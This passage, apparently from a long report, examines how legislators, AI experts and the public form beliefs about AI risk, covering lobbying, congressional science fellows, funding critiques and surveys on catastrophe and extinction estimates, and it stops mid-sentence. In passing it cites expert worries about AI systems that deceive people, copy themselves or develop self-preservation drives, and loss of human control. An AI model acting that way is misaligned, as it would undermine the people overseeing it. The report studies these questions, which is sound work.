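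None of this shows that legislators believed what they heard. Dagens PS's *Google fick 302 möten i Bryssel* summarises a Financial Times count of meetings with senior European Union officials and members of the European Parliament since June 2024. Google had 302 meetings, more than any European company, and the environmental group WWF had 431. Yet WWF and its allies largely failed to stop the EU from weakening parts of its environmental programme, partly because they had mostly met Green and left-wing members, who are in the minority. The American companies had met members across the political spectrum. In Washington, staff of both parties similarly complained to Kirshenbaum that scientists mostly visit Democrats.

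Campaigners also reach legislators through messages from constituents, which offices treat as a sign of what voters want. According to lgonza, ControlAI's British subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails, many of them presumably using the tool the group provides. Such messages can be sincere, but they do not show what constituents would have worried about unprompted.

### What lawmakers did not know

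Some parliamentarians seem to have shared the imaginary aide's belief that somebody would have to program an AI system to lie. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, which covers her meetings up to February 2026, García Martínez writes that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that no engineer programs a system to deceive its users or resist being shut down. Her earlier post mentions people who assumed that a system must be conscious or evil to scheme. She does not report how many held either belief.

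Her later post quotes similar observations from an American advocate who writes as Mass_Driver. In December 2024 he told staff in at least five congressional offices, including some of Judiciary Committee members, that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers, which surprised them very much. In February 2025 a member of the House did not know that people cannot simply look inside a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and see how it reaches its answers. Two months later a district office director asked for material explaining what a data centre was.

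Mass_Driver's point about whistleblowers is too broad. Laws that protect employees who report, say, securities fraud apply at AI companies as they do elsewhere. But an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law may have no such protection, and this is the gap that matters for AI risk. A legislator who assumed that any employee with a serious warning could safely speak up would see less need for a new law. Someone who took Mass_Driver's sentence literally would wrongly believe that no employee could.

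Policymakers who seem ignorant about AI risk sometimes just have different expectations of how institutions behave. One British parliamentarian told García Martínez that if a company were building a system with unacceptable risks, its board would stop it. An expert who disagrees has to discuss how boards behave rather than how neural networks work, and may know less about boards than the parliamentarian does.

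Mass_Driver and García Martínez both argue that the field should spend more on advocacy, and striking examples of ignorance support their case. Neither describes the offices that already understood. Still, both report specific misconceptions and have no obvious reason to invent details such as the official who had to ask about data centres.

### What scientists learned in Congress

Experts who go to work in legislatures also admit how little they knew about how these institutions work. A materials scientist who spent a year in the Senate wrote of Congress in IEEE-USA InSight that "almost no one knows how it works." On her first morning in the Senate, Kirshenbaum spent about ten minutes thinking that "R&D" meant research and development, when her colleagues were talking about Republicans and Democrats. Victoria Houed applied in 2019 to TechCongress, a nonprofit that places technologists in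 congressional offices, and ended up working for the Speaker of the House. She had assumed that the loudest members on social media held the power. In Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026), she says that leadership posts, committee seats and length of service all matter more than good ideas.

Committees do most of the work of shaping a bill, and outsiders often confuse the different kinds of meetings they hold. Maryland Sea Grant's *From the Lab Bench to Capitol Hill*, another scientist's account, explains that a briefing is like a seminar, where members and staff try to understand an issue. At a hearing, witnesses testify on the record. At a markup, members edit the text of the bill. An AI researcher who waits until the hearing to raise a technical objection that staff could have dealt with at a briefing has probably raised it too late and to the wrong audience.

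Kiri Wagstaff, who had worked on machine learning at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, advised Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona on AI in 2023 and 2024. She had never written a bill before. *What I Learned as an AI Advisor in the U.S. Congress* (Wagstaff, 2025) describes what happened to one of her projects, a national campaign to teach consumers what AI can and cannot do. This aim was far less contentious than limiting what developers may build.

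Kelly, a Democrat, needed a Republican partner, ideally one on the Commerce Committee, which would decide whether the bill advanced. One office objected that Kelly was not on that committee, another was focused on a different AI topic, and a third asked whether the bill could cost nothing. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota eventually agreed, and the two introduced it on July 30, 2024. It did not pass before that Congress ended, and in May 2025 its supporters merged it with another pair of senators' bill. The new version kept the public campaign but dropped the national strategy and provided no money. By July it was pending in the Commerce Committee.

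The original bill's progress depended on who sat on which committee, what the bill cost and what other offices were busy with. An expert could have improved its account of AI without changing any of these. Wagstaff also lists things Congress can do about AI short of regulating it, such as holding hearings, ordering an agency to do a study or requesting a report from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. A researcher who knows only about bills and bans may ask an office for something it can't deliver and overlook a report the office could request.

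Experts can be wrong about the law as well as the procedure. Serena Booth, a computer scientist who served on the Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee, writes in *Lessons Learned as an AI Policy Advisor in the United States Senate* that many people wrongly believe AI is not regulated in any meaningful way. Booth cites the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which requires lenders to explain why they refused a loan. The act does not mention AI, but Booth argues that it effectively rules out using deep learning to decide who gets credit, because deep learning's decisions are hard to explain. Wagstaff (2026), who arrived in Washington in the same group of fellows, tells audiences in *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress* that the country has almost no federal AI regulation so far. Wagstaff is talking about laws written for AI and Booth about older laws that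 also cover it, so a senator who heard only one of them could be badly misinformed.

These accounts come from people who chose to spend a year or more in politics and mostly enjoyed it. Scientists who tried it and gave up might describe Congress less favorably. But these people worked in different offices and on different subjects, and they agree that their training taught them little about how legislation moves through Congress.

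### How lawmakers learn from one another

Legislators get some of their ideas about AI from one another. On April 16, 2026, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable with AI executives, academics and companies that use AI. AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) reports that the members' worries differed widely. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, was alarmed that federal workers might be giving sensitive data to chatbots. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that an AI system with moral objections could prevent American forces from killing an enemy. Yassamin Ansari of Arizona raised energy use and the war with Iran. Eric Burlison of Missouri praised an automated factory and later asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms.

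Then Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether anyone on the panel believed that the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, said he did not think AI would kill us, though he wanted the government to pay for safety research. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, warned about the country losing its competitive edge. In AP's account, nobody gave a probability or time period. A member who came to hear about extinction would have learned that one expert was not worried about it but colleagues in both parties were.

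Some state legislators have a more regular arrangement, a private Signal group chat called "Frontier AI Legislators" founded by Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly. According to Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy*, it has nine members from seven states. Bores says lobbyists were going from state to state and sometimes saying different things to different people. In the chat, members can compare what they have heard. They also warn one another about how a bill in one state could affect others. Bores and his co-sponsor removed a section on outside audits from New York's AI safety law partly because members in other states feared that lobbyists would treat its weakened wording as the most any state should require.

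Comparing notes is an easy way for legislators with no technical training to catch a lobbyist in an inconsistency. It works less well against errors that everyone in the group shares. All nine members are Democrats, and they spoke to Axios as supporters of stronger rules.

### People who work on both sides

Experts and decision-makers overlap, as Kirshenbaum, Wagstaff and Booth show. Roll Call reports that TechCongress has placed 140 technologists in congressional offices since it began more than a decade ago, and that two-thirds of its fellows go on to public service or nonprofits. Houed later worked on AI policy at the Commerce Department. Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute also belong to both groups. People also move from government to industry. UA.News' *UK government held 137 business meetings on data centres*, which relays findings by the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption,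 reports that 38 ministers, senior officials and special advisers took jobs at companies in the AI sector between July 2024 and September 2026.

Congress has 535 voting members, so with only 140 fellows in more than ten years, most offices have never had one. Wagstaff reports that the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which ran her fellowship, had 36 congressional fellows for about 90 openings. Offices seem to want more scientists than are available.

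Some officials also learn things before most experts do. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave staff of the House Homeland Security Committee separate classified briefings on what their new models meant for cybersecurity (Anews, *OpenAI, Anthropic brief US House Committee over new AI models*, 2026). The committee also helped host a closed-door demonstration where House members saw AI systems without their safety guardrails (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met lawmakers privately to discuss models the company had not yet released (The Free Press Journal, *'I Mean There Could Be, Yeah'*).

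Information also passed from the government to Altman, who had by then seen its proposed framework for evaluating advanced models. The White House completed the framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reports that many details of the process remain confidential. Altman, whose company's models the framework covered, could therefore read it when independent researchers who wanted to criticise it could not.

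Company staff and a few officials know the most about these subjects, while many university researchers and most of Congress are among those who know the least. An ordinary congressional office is still largely cut off from the experts, because its staff have no clearance for the classified session and no fellow to explain the system card.

### The complaint about funded fellows

Critics object that the people who link experts and policymakers bring their funders' priorities to the job. Most of the criticism concerns the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays the salaries of technology fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. It began in 2022 with money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that is concerned with the long-term dangers of AI and financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government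 Oversight, a watchdog group, argues in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* that fellows should not work on policies in which their funder has an interest. Other critics fear that attention to distant catastrophes will distract Congress from regulating the harms AI already causes.

Kirshenbaum's interviews make the objection more serious than the number of fellows would suggest. Staff turn first to whoever is closest, and a fellow sits in the same office. The fellow can decide which papers the senator sees and which visitors get a meeting, while even the Chamber of Commerce's 91 lobbyists have to ask for one. Even an honest fellow who has spent years among people who worry about extinction could consider it the obvious place to start.

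Like advocacy by scientists, placing fellows in offices is usually defended on the ground that an office without a fellow relies more on the other people it can reach, most of whom represent companies. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, goes further in Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, arguing that governments are so short of expertise that they often don't know what to ask, and need industry's help to regulate well. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project replies that officials should collect all the information they can from AI companies, but that the companies "should be the subjects of regulation, rather than its author." Stretton could make the same objection to foundations, and to advocates such as ControlAI, whose staff helped draft an amendment in the House of Commons.

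Both sides are arguing from incentives. To find out whether fellows skew what lawmakers hear, researchers would have to compare the memos and bills of offices that had a fellow with those of similar offices that didn't. That comparison is difficult because an office that asks for a technology fellow probably already cared more about technology. Travis Moore, the former congressional aide who founded TechCongress, believes that the expertise "needs to live in-house". Congress could meet Stretton's objection by paying for such posts itself, but it would have to compete with the salaries that made people in Silicon Valley doubt Moore would find anyone willing to come.

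## What surveys show about the beliefs of experts, officials and the public

Experts, officials and the public get their information about AI from different places, but surveys suggest that they agree more than the public debate implies. Experts expect far more good from AI than other people do, but the groups fear many of the same harms. Some of the widest disagreements about extinction are among experts.

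### Shared fears and unequal hopes

In the summer and autumn of 2024 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked American adults and AI experts the same questions. *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 51 percent of the public felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 15 percent of the experts. The gap was wider on personal effects, where 76 percent of the experts but only 24 percent of the public thought AI was more likely to benefit than harm them personally.

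Experts and the public often had similar levels of concern about particular harms. Seventy percent of experts and 66 percent of the public were very or extremely concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 55 percent of each group felt that way about bias. The main exception was jobs, which 56 percent of the public and 25 percent of experts were worried about. Both groups more often feared that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

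*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 4,260 researchers, a larger expert sample than Pew's 1,013. In June and July 2024, the team emailed researchers around the world who had recently published AI papers, then compared their replies with surveys of the British public from 2023. Nine percent of the researchers thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28 percent of the public. But when asked to pick harms from a list, both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The comparison is loose because the researchers worked in 92 countries and answered a year later than the public, though those in Britain gave similar answers to the rest.

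O'Donovan and colleagues also asked researchers to name their greatest worry about AI. Only 3 percent named existential risk, which the paper presents as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets. But this figure doesn't measure how many researchers take extinction seriously. Someone who gives extinction a 10 percent chance might still name misinformation, because it is already happening. No single worry drew more than 11 percent, and another 4 percent of researchers named worries that were coded separately as "alignment and control". Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reports that when the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers for probabilities, roughly 40 percent put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10 percent. O'Donovan and colleagues object that such questions treat researchers as if they could foresee the future, which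 is a fair complaint about the 40 percent figure.

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them also in Germany. Each person rated 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100. On average, the experts found the developments more likely than the public did (25 against 13), less risky (19 against 35) and more useful (15 against −5). When judging whether a development would be good or bad overall, experts gave its benefits about three times as much weight as its risks, while the public gave benefits about twice as much weight as risks.

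These figures are ratings, not probabilities, and only about 25 experts can have rated any one statement. Oddly, both groups saw more personal risk in an AI that "knows everything about me" than in one that "destroys humanity". Presumably they rated the second lower because they thought it unlikely. If so, the risk scores mix how bad an outcome would be with how likely it is.

The MIT study of expert opinion kept the two apart. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 272 experts in late 2025 by the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. Over three rounds the experts judged how severe 24 risks would be in the next five years. The top five were:

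- dangerous capabilities, such as a system's ability to deceive people or copy itself
- competitive dynamics, meaning a race that pushes developers to release unsafe systems
- weapons and cyberattacks
- the centralisation of power
- false information

Their average scores ran only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale, so the order within the five means little.

The experts also gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody took new precautions. Dangerous capabilities had the highest figure, 21.5 percent, which fell to 12 percent if governments and companies took cost-effective measures. But "catastrophe" here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale harm to something intangible, such as democratic norms. A single cyberattack would count if it caused more than $100 billion in losses. A senator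 who saw these figures next to Hubinger's "more than 10 percent" could easily conclude that the panel agreed with Hubinger, whose estimate was for the death of everyone.

Saeri and colleagues caution that the percentages summarise belief and do not measure how often such things happen. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, but did not influence the analysis. MIT's plain-language summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, lists policymakers from national governments among the participants, so some "expert" answers come from officials.

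### How people can worry more and predict less

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, it asked them how likely AI was to cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did at least $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The institute's post *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports median answers of 62 percent for experts, 70 percent for superforecasters and 35 percent for the public, but doesn't give the number of respondents. An earlier round, described in the institute's *Wave 2* (2025), had 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

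So the public, which in Pew's survey was far more worried about AI, gave the defined event little more than half the probability that experts did. These findings are consistent. A bookkeeper might be more concerned than excited because they expect AI to take over bookkeeping and leave people lonelier. But neither harm is an event that kills 50 people or destroys $100 billion, and the bookkeeper might give such an event a 20 percent chance. An engineer might expect AI to run power grids and hospitals, and think that one of those systems is quite likely to fail badly over almost 25 years. The engineer might put the chance at 80 percent and still be excited, because they expect the same systems to save many more people than they kill.

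Several survey results fit this explanation. In Pew's survey, the public was much more worried than the experts about jobs and the loss of human connection, two concerns the forecasting question leaves out. Experts also expect AI to be able to do more than the public does, and a disaster caused by AI in critical infrastructure, one of the causes the panel mentioned most, can only happen if AI is used there. Experts are also more likely to see large dangers and large benefits together. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which 41 percent did so, compared with 21 percent of the public.

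These estimates also cover a long period. If the danger stayed constant, 62 percent by the end of 2050 would amount to about 4 percent a year, and the public's 35 percent to a little under 2 percent a year, though a person could reasonably be alarmed by either.

The public sometimes rates an outcome as more likely than experts do. In Germany, Brauner and colleagues found that the public rated "AI destroys humanity" at −20 for likelihood, while experts rated it at −76. The public also thought it more likely than not that humans would lose control of AI, while the experts thought it unlikely. The public's likelihood ratings were closer together than the experts', perhaps because people who feel unsure avoid extreme answers. If so, the public would give lower ratings than experts to events that experts consider likely, and higher ratings to events that experts consider very unlikely. This explanation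 is a guess, since the Forecasting Research Institute offers no reason for the gap. A proper test would ask the same people how worried they are and what probability they give. The wording of the questions can also affect the answers.

### What national security practitioners expect

The most detailed recent evidence about officials comes from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, which surveyed 111 national security practitioners between April 30 and July 15, 2026. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 87 percent of respondents were serving or had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. Of those, 47 percent had worked in the Defense Department, 36 percent in the State Department and 17 percent in or for Congress. Respondents included retired generals and former under secretaries.

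Respondents' median best guess for when AI systems would have human-level knowledge and intelligence in every domain was 2032, and 80 percent expected such systems by 2035. The median for systems that significantly surpass humans in every domain was 2038, although twenty respondents said such systems would never exist. Respondents were evenly split, at 39 percent each, on whether reliable warning signs would precede the human-level systems.

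The median respondent put the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years at 33 percent, and 87 percent of respondents put it at 10 percent or more. Respondents were deeply divided. The middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent, and answers clustered towards both ends. Respondents may have been imagining different things. In written comments, several described a loss of control as a slow process in which officials stop understanding what they have handed over to machines, which is easier to believe in than a sudden revolt.

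Their estimates of mass death were much lower. Only 26 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and a majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1 percent. Many of these practitioners evidently think that humans could lose control of AI and survive. Most would find Hubinger's estimate extreme, and an expert who briefed them as if "loss of control" and "extinction" meant the same thing would misjudge their views. Misuse by adversaries was among the top three national security threats for 72 percent of them, and 39 percent included people gradually ceding decisions to AI.

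The Institute's most prominent result compares how likely respondents thought an AI-caused catastrophe was by 2050 with how much catastrophic risk they thought society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI. It reports that 61 percent put the risk at or above their own limit. That is 34 people, because only 56 of the 111 respondents gave a concrete answer to both questions. Forty-five percent of the 56 placed the risk in a higher range than their limit, 16 percent in the same range and 39 percent in a lower one.

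Some of the Institute's own statements overstate these results. In the foreword, Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, and Philip Reiner, the Institute's chief executive, write that a majority of respondents put the risk at or above their threshold, and that this finding rests on conversations with over 100 experts. The 34 people who did so are less than a third of the sample. Elsewhere Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that most believe the risk already exceeds their threshold, but even among the 56, fewer than half placed it above the threshold. The result can't support a claim about what the national security establishment believes, but it is still worth a legislator's attention because 25 people with long experience of national security thought the country was running a risk they considered unacceptable.

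The sample could not support such a claim anyway. The Institute invited 350 people through its professional networks, asked participants to suggest others and offered each $150. More than 93 percent had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85 percent dealt with AI's risks and opportunities in their jobs. By contrast, most of the British parliamentarians whom García Martínez met had only tried a chatbot. Respondents also complained that their colleagues underestimated how fast AI was moving ("We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote), so their own views are unlikely to be typical.

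The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey and was a partner in it, also hosts an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say that supporters do not determine their conclusions, and the low extinction estimates are not what a campaigner would want. But a funder can affect a survey through the choice of subject alone. Asking people for the probability of catastrophe and then for the highest probability they would accept will produce a headline about the gap, which questions only about jobs or Chinese competition would not.

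OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face on July 21, six days after the survey closed, so the answers do not include any reaction to that disclosure.

### Why experts disagree with one another

Legislators will not find a single expert view of AI risk. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and about half from each expert's uncertainty about their own answer. Even if the experts came to agree, a great deal of uncertainty would remain.

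One explanation is that some experts know the arguments for concern and others don't. Field surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience, a different 111 from the Institute's, and found two clusters of belief. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool that somebody can always switch off. People in the other expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation. The least concerned were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. For example, 63 percent of the whole sample had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. (Field's abstract says that only 21 percent had heard of it, which doesn't fit the table of results.)

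Field concludes that communication should start with these concepts. This again assumes the deficit model, here applied to experts. The survey can't confirm it, because learning about instrumental convergence may make people worry, but people who already worry are also more likely to read about it. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge.

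Discussion between well-informed opponents has not produced agreement either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project with 22 people who disagreed about the risk. The concerned group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics at 0.12 percent. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reports that months of structured exchange produced little convergence, and that the disagreement was more about forecasts and cause and effect than about morals.

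Koçak and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method. They used a group of language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and 2026 into individual premises. They then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for where their reasoning first became incompatible. In the debate about existential risk, 40 percent of those points concerned causal beliefs, 26 percent forecasts, 19 percent current facts and 11 percent values. The figure for current facts was half what would be expected from their share of the premises.

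The disagreement between Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy illustrates the pattern. LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, thinks the danger is overstated, while Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks superintelligence cannot be controlled. Both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects capabilities to grow gradually and thinks many good AI systems could contain the damage from a bad one. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves and thinks it could be impossible to recover from the first failure. Another test result from a current model would probably not settle this, because they disagree about how today's systems lead to later ones.

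People disagree about other risks for different reasons. On jobs, nearly half of the basic disagreements were about forecasts, mainly about whether AI will create new work as earlier technologies did. On human relationships, values mattered more. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded an AI companion company, offered evidence that such companions reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute this evidence but questioned whether people should want comfort from a machine.

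Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and Koçak and colleagues analyse what the guests said, which may differ from the reasons they hold their views. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had reservations about very few, but this check did not cover the later step of classifying disagreements. Guests also rarely have to choose a policy on a podcast, so disagreements about how much to give up for safety may not come up.

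### Shared concern, partisan remedies

For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed state legislators about AI policy. They emailed 7,355 legislators in December 2021 and received responses from 129 offices in 44 states by early 2022. Of those who responded, 73 percent said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern (76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans). Sixty-five percent thought it better to start regulating immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties.

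The parties disagreed more about how to oversee AI. Formal government regulation was supported by 67 percent of Democrats but only 38 percent of Republicans. Most Republicans preferred looser oversight or leaving it to industry. Republicans were also 31 percentage points less likely than Democrats to want the government to build its own AI expertise, and they ranked private companies much higher among the groups worth listening to. On specific questions about ethics or security, both parties were about equally willing to hear from academics, which is encouraging for experts who hope to brief both sides.

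A bill in Idaho shows how a party difference can appear or disappear as a bill changes. In 2019 its Republican sponsor wanted to require makers of the software that helps decide who is released before trial to show that it was free of bias. Opponents denied that there was any racial bias to correct. The sponsor then dropped that requirement and stressed transparency, which legislators could support without changing their minds about whether the software was biased. The Republican-dominated legislature passed the bill unanimously.

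The survey included only about 43 Democrats, so it could easily have missed a real ten-point gap in concern. That makes the parties' apparent agreement on concern less certain than their split on regulation. The survey also predates ChatGPT, and Jacobson and colleagues think the parties have since moved further apart. However, Pew's 2024 figures show a similar pattern among voters. Majorities in both parties feared too little regulation, but 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively.

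A general question about worry cannot show whether people disagree over facts, trust or values, a distinction Renn draws. One legislator may doubt that tests can predict what later models will do, while another may want the tests done but not by a federal agency. Both may say they are very worried about AI and vote against mandatory testing.

### What the surveys leave open

None of these surveys asked lawmakers, experts and the public the same question at the same time. The forecasting panel has no separate group of officials, the Institute's practitioners come mainly from the executive branch, and the state legislators answered before most people had used a chatbot like ChatGPT. The current Congress's views on the probability of extinction are unknown.

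Most of the people invited to these surveys also did not reply. The response rate was about 2 percent among the state legislators, under 8 percent among O'Donovan's researchers, and roughly a third among those the Institute approached. People who find AI alarming may be more likely to answer, but so may people who are tired of hearing about extinction and want to dispute the risk. The published figures are not enough to determine which effect is larger.

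Telling where a belief came from is even harder. In Pew's survey, 60 percent of the AI experts at universities had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those at private companies. Company staff may be more confident because they see safety work that outsiders don't, because pay and loyalty affect their views, or because people who distrust the industry avoid working in it. A single survey would give the same result under all three explanations. In the Delphi study, the experts also read one another's reasons between rounds, so the study itself helped inform their answers.

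Surveying the same people before and after they change jobs would help show whether the job changes their beliefs. The technologists whom TechCongress places in congressional offices could estimate AI risk before they start and again a year later, and keep a record of what they read and whom they met. Applicants who narrowly missed a place could answer the same questions. If the fellows' beliefs changed and the other applicants' did not, working in Congress would be a likely cause, though researchers would still need the records to tell whether briefings or colleagues had changed the fellows' minds.

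## How wording changes a risk estimate and what people understand by it

Few people have a probability of AI catastrophe in mind until a researcher asks for one, though surveys that compare experts with the public treat the percentages people give as reports of what they believe. The wording of the question can change the answer. Someone else then writes up the answer, often in different words, which readers have to interpret. The number's meaning can change at any of these steps, even when everyone involved is honest and careful.

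### From 5 percent to 1 in 15 million

Elicitation is the procedure for obtaining a probability or judgement from people. The most dramatic known example of its effects in this field comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. Experts on existential risk and superforecasters estimated the chances of various disasters and tried to change one another's minds. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median probability of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, was 6 percent among the experts and 1 percent among the superforecasters.

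For comparison, the Institute surveyed 912 college graduates recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Their median estimate was 5 percent for extinction from any cause and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI.

The Institute then showed the same group ten events with known probabilities, such as a fair coin landing on tails (1 in 2), a person dying from a lightning strike in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). It asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of extinction by 2100. The median answers were 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The estimate for extinction from any cause had fallen from 5 percent (1 in 20) by a factor of 750,000.

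The second survey changed both the answer format and the accompanying examples. People who answer in percentages tend to use whole numbers, so their lowest answer above zero is usually 1%. The examples about lightning and presidents showed respondents how small a probability can get, but may also have lowered their answers through anchoring, the tendency to give estimates close to a number one has just seen.

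In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the Institute's research director, describes a follow-up that suggests anchoring. The Institute removed the lowest-probability examples from the list, and several people chose the lowest number left. Karger says they may be bad at judging small probabilities, or they may have been trying to say that the risk is very low. If the second explanation is right, "1 in 15 million" means something like "as unlikely as the least likely things on your list", and is no more precise a belief than "5 percent" was.

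Comments on the Institute's announcement suggest a way to separate the two causes. Researchers could ask one group for percentages and another for "1 in X", and give half of each group examples of rare events and the other half examples of everyday ones, such as a die landing on five. The examples would be the cause if people who saw rare events gave tiny estimates in either format, and the format would be the cause if people asked for "1 in X" gave tiny estimates whichever examples they saw.

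Giving people examples of other risks can also improve their estimates. During the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million, then raised the estimate to 1 in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning. Karger put the true figure at around 1 in 50,000. Because mortality statistics provide the answers to such questions, researchers can test which way of asking produces the most accurate forecasts. Karger's colleague Pavel Atanasov was running such an experiment, but at the time it had forecasts from only a few hundred people. Even a clear result would leave some doubt about extinction, because a method that works for bee stings may not work for an unprecedented event.

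When Karger gave the interview, the Institute had not asked experts or superforecasters the second question. One of its employees, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on them, since most of the experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but a critic replied that a much smaller effect could still be enormous. If the format made the experts' answers only 1,000 times lower, their 6 percent estimate would become about 1 in 17,000.

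Officials are susceptible to this too. Karger recalls a New York Times podcast on which Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, gave odds on AI causing human extinction. Khan said she was an optimist who would err on the low side, then gave a figure of about 15 percent. That is above the minimum in Hubinger's estimate and more than twice the tournament experts' median for extinction from all causes. Khan may have believed it, or may have chosen a number that sounded small. When Schumer asked a room of experts for their p(doom), nobody gave them a list of reference points, so some of the variation in their answers may also have come from choosing numbers by how they sounded.

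### Every task and every occupation

An older series of surveys shows that experts' answers also depend on wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers that AI Impacts ran in the autumn of 2023. AI Impacts asked 1,714 of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 774 of them when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. The combined forecast reached a 50 percent chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

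An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so a 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is hard to defend. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also had gaps of more than 60 years. Grace and colleagues say they do not know the reason, but they list several differences between the questions. Only the tasks question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupations question came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Respondents who had just been asked about surgeons may have been thinking about when hospitals would accept a robot surgeon, although the question was only about when one would be feasible.

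The surveys also asked about dates in two ways. Some researchers gave the probability that machines would reach the milestone within 10, 20 and 50 years. Others gave the number of years until the probability would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. Both forms ask for points on the same curve, yet on the question about tasks, the 50 percent mark was 34 years away with the first form and 17 years away with the second. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first survey in the series, had noted that respondents did not treat the two forms as equivalent and that earlier research gave no clear guidance on which was more accurate. Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight, so the widely quoted year 2047 comes from combining two sets of answers that differ by a factor of two.

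These dates are now outdated as forecasts of AI progress, but the lesson about method still applies to the survey's figures on risk. Depending on the question, between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. A campaigner could truthfully tell a senator that "more than half" of the researchers gave such an answer, and a sceptic could truthfully say "fewer than four in ten".

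### A share of panellists becomes a probability

Even a well-understood answer can acquire a new meaning when someone summarises it. In 2025 this happened to the Forecasting Research Institute's own panel of experts, whose forecasts policymakers are meant to use. The error arose in four steps:

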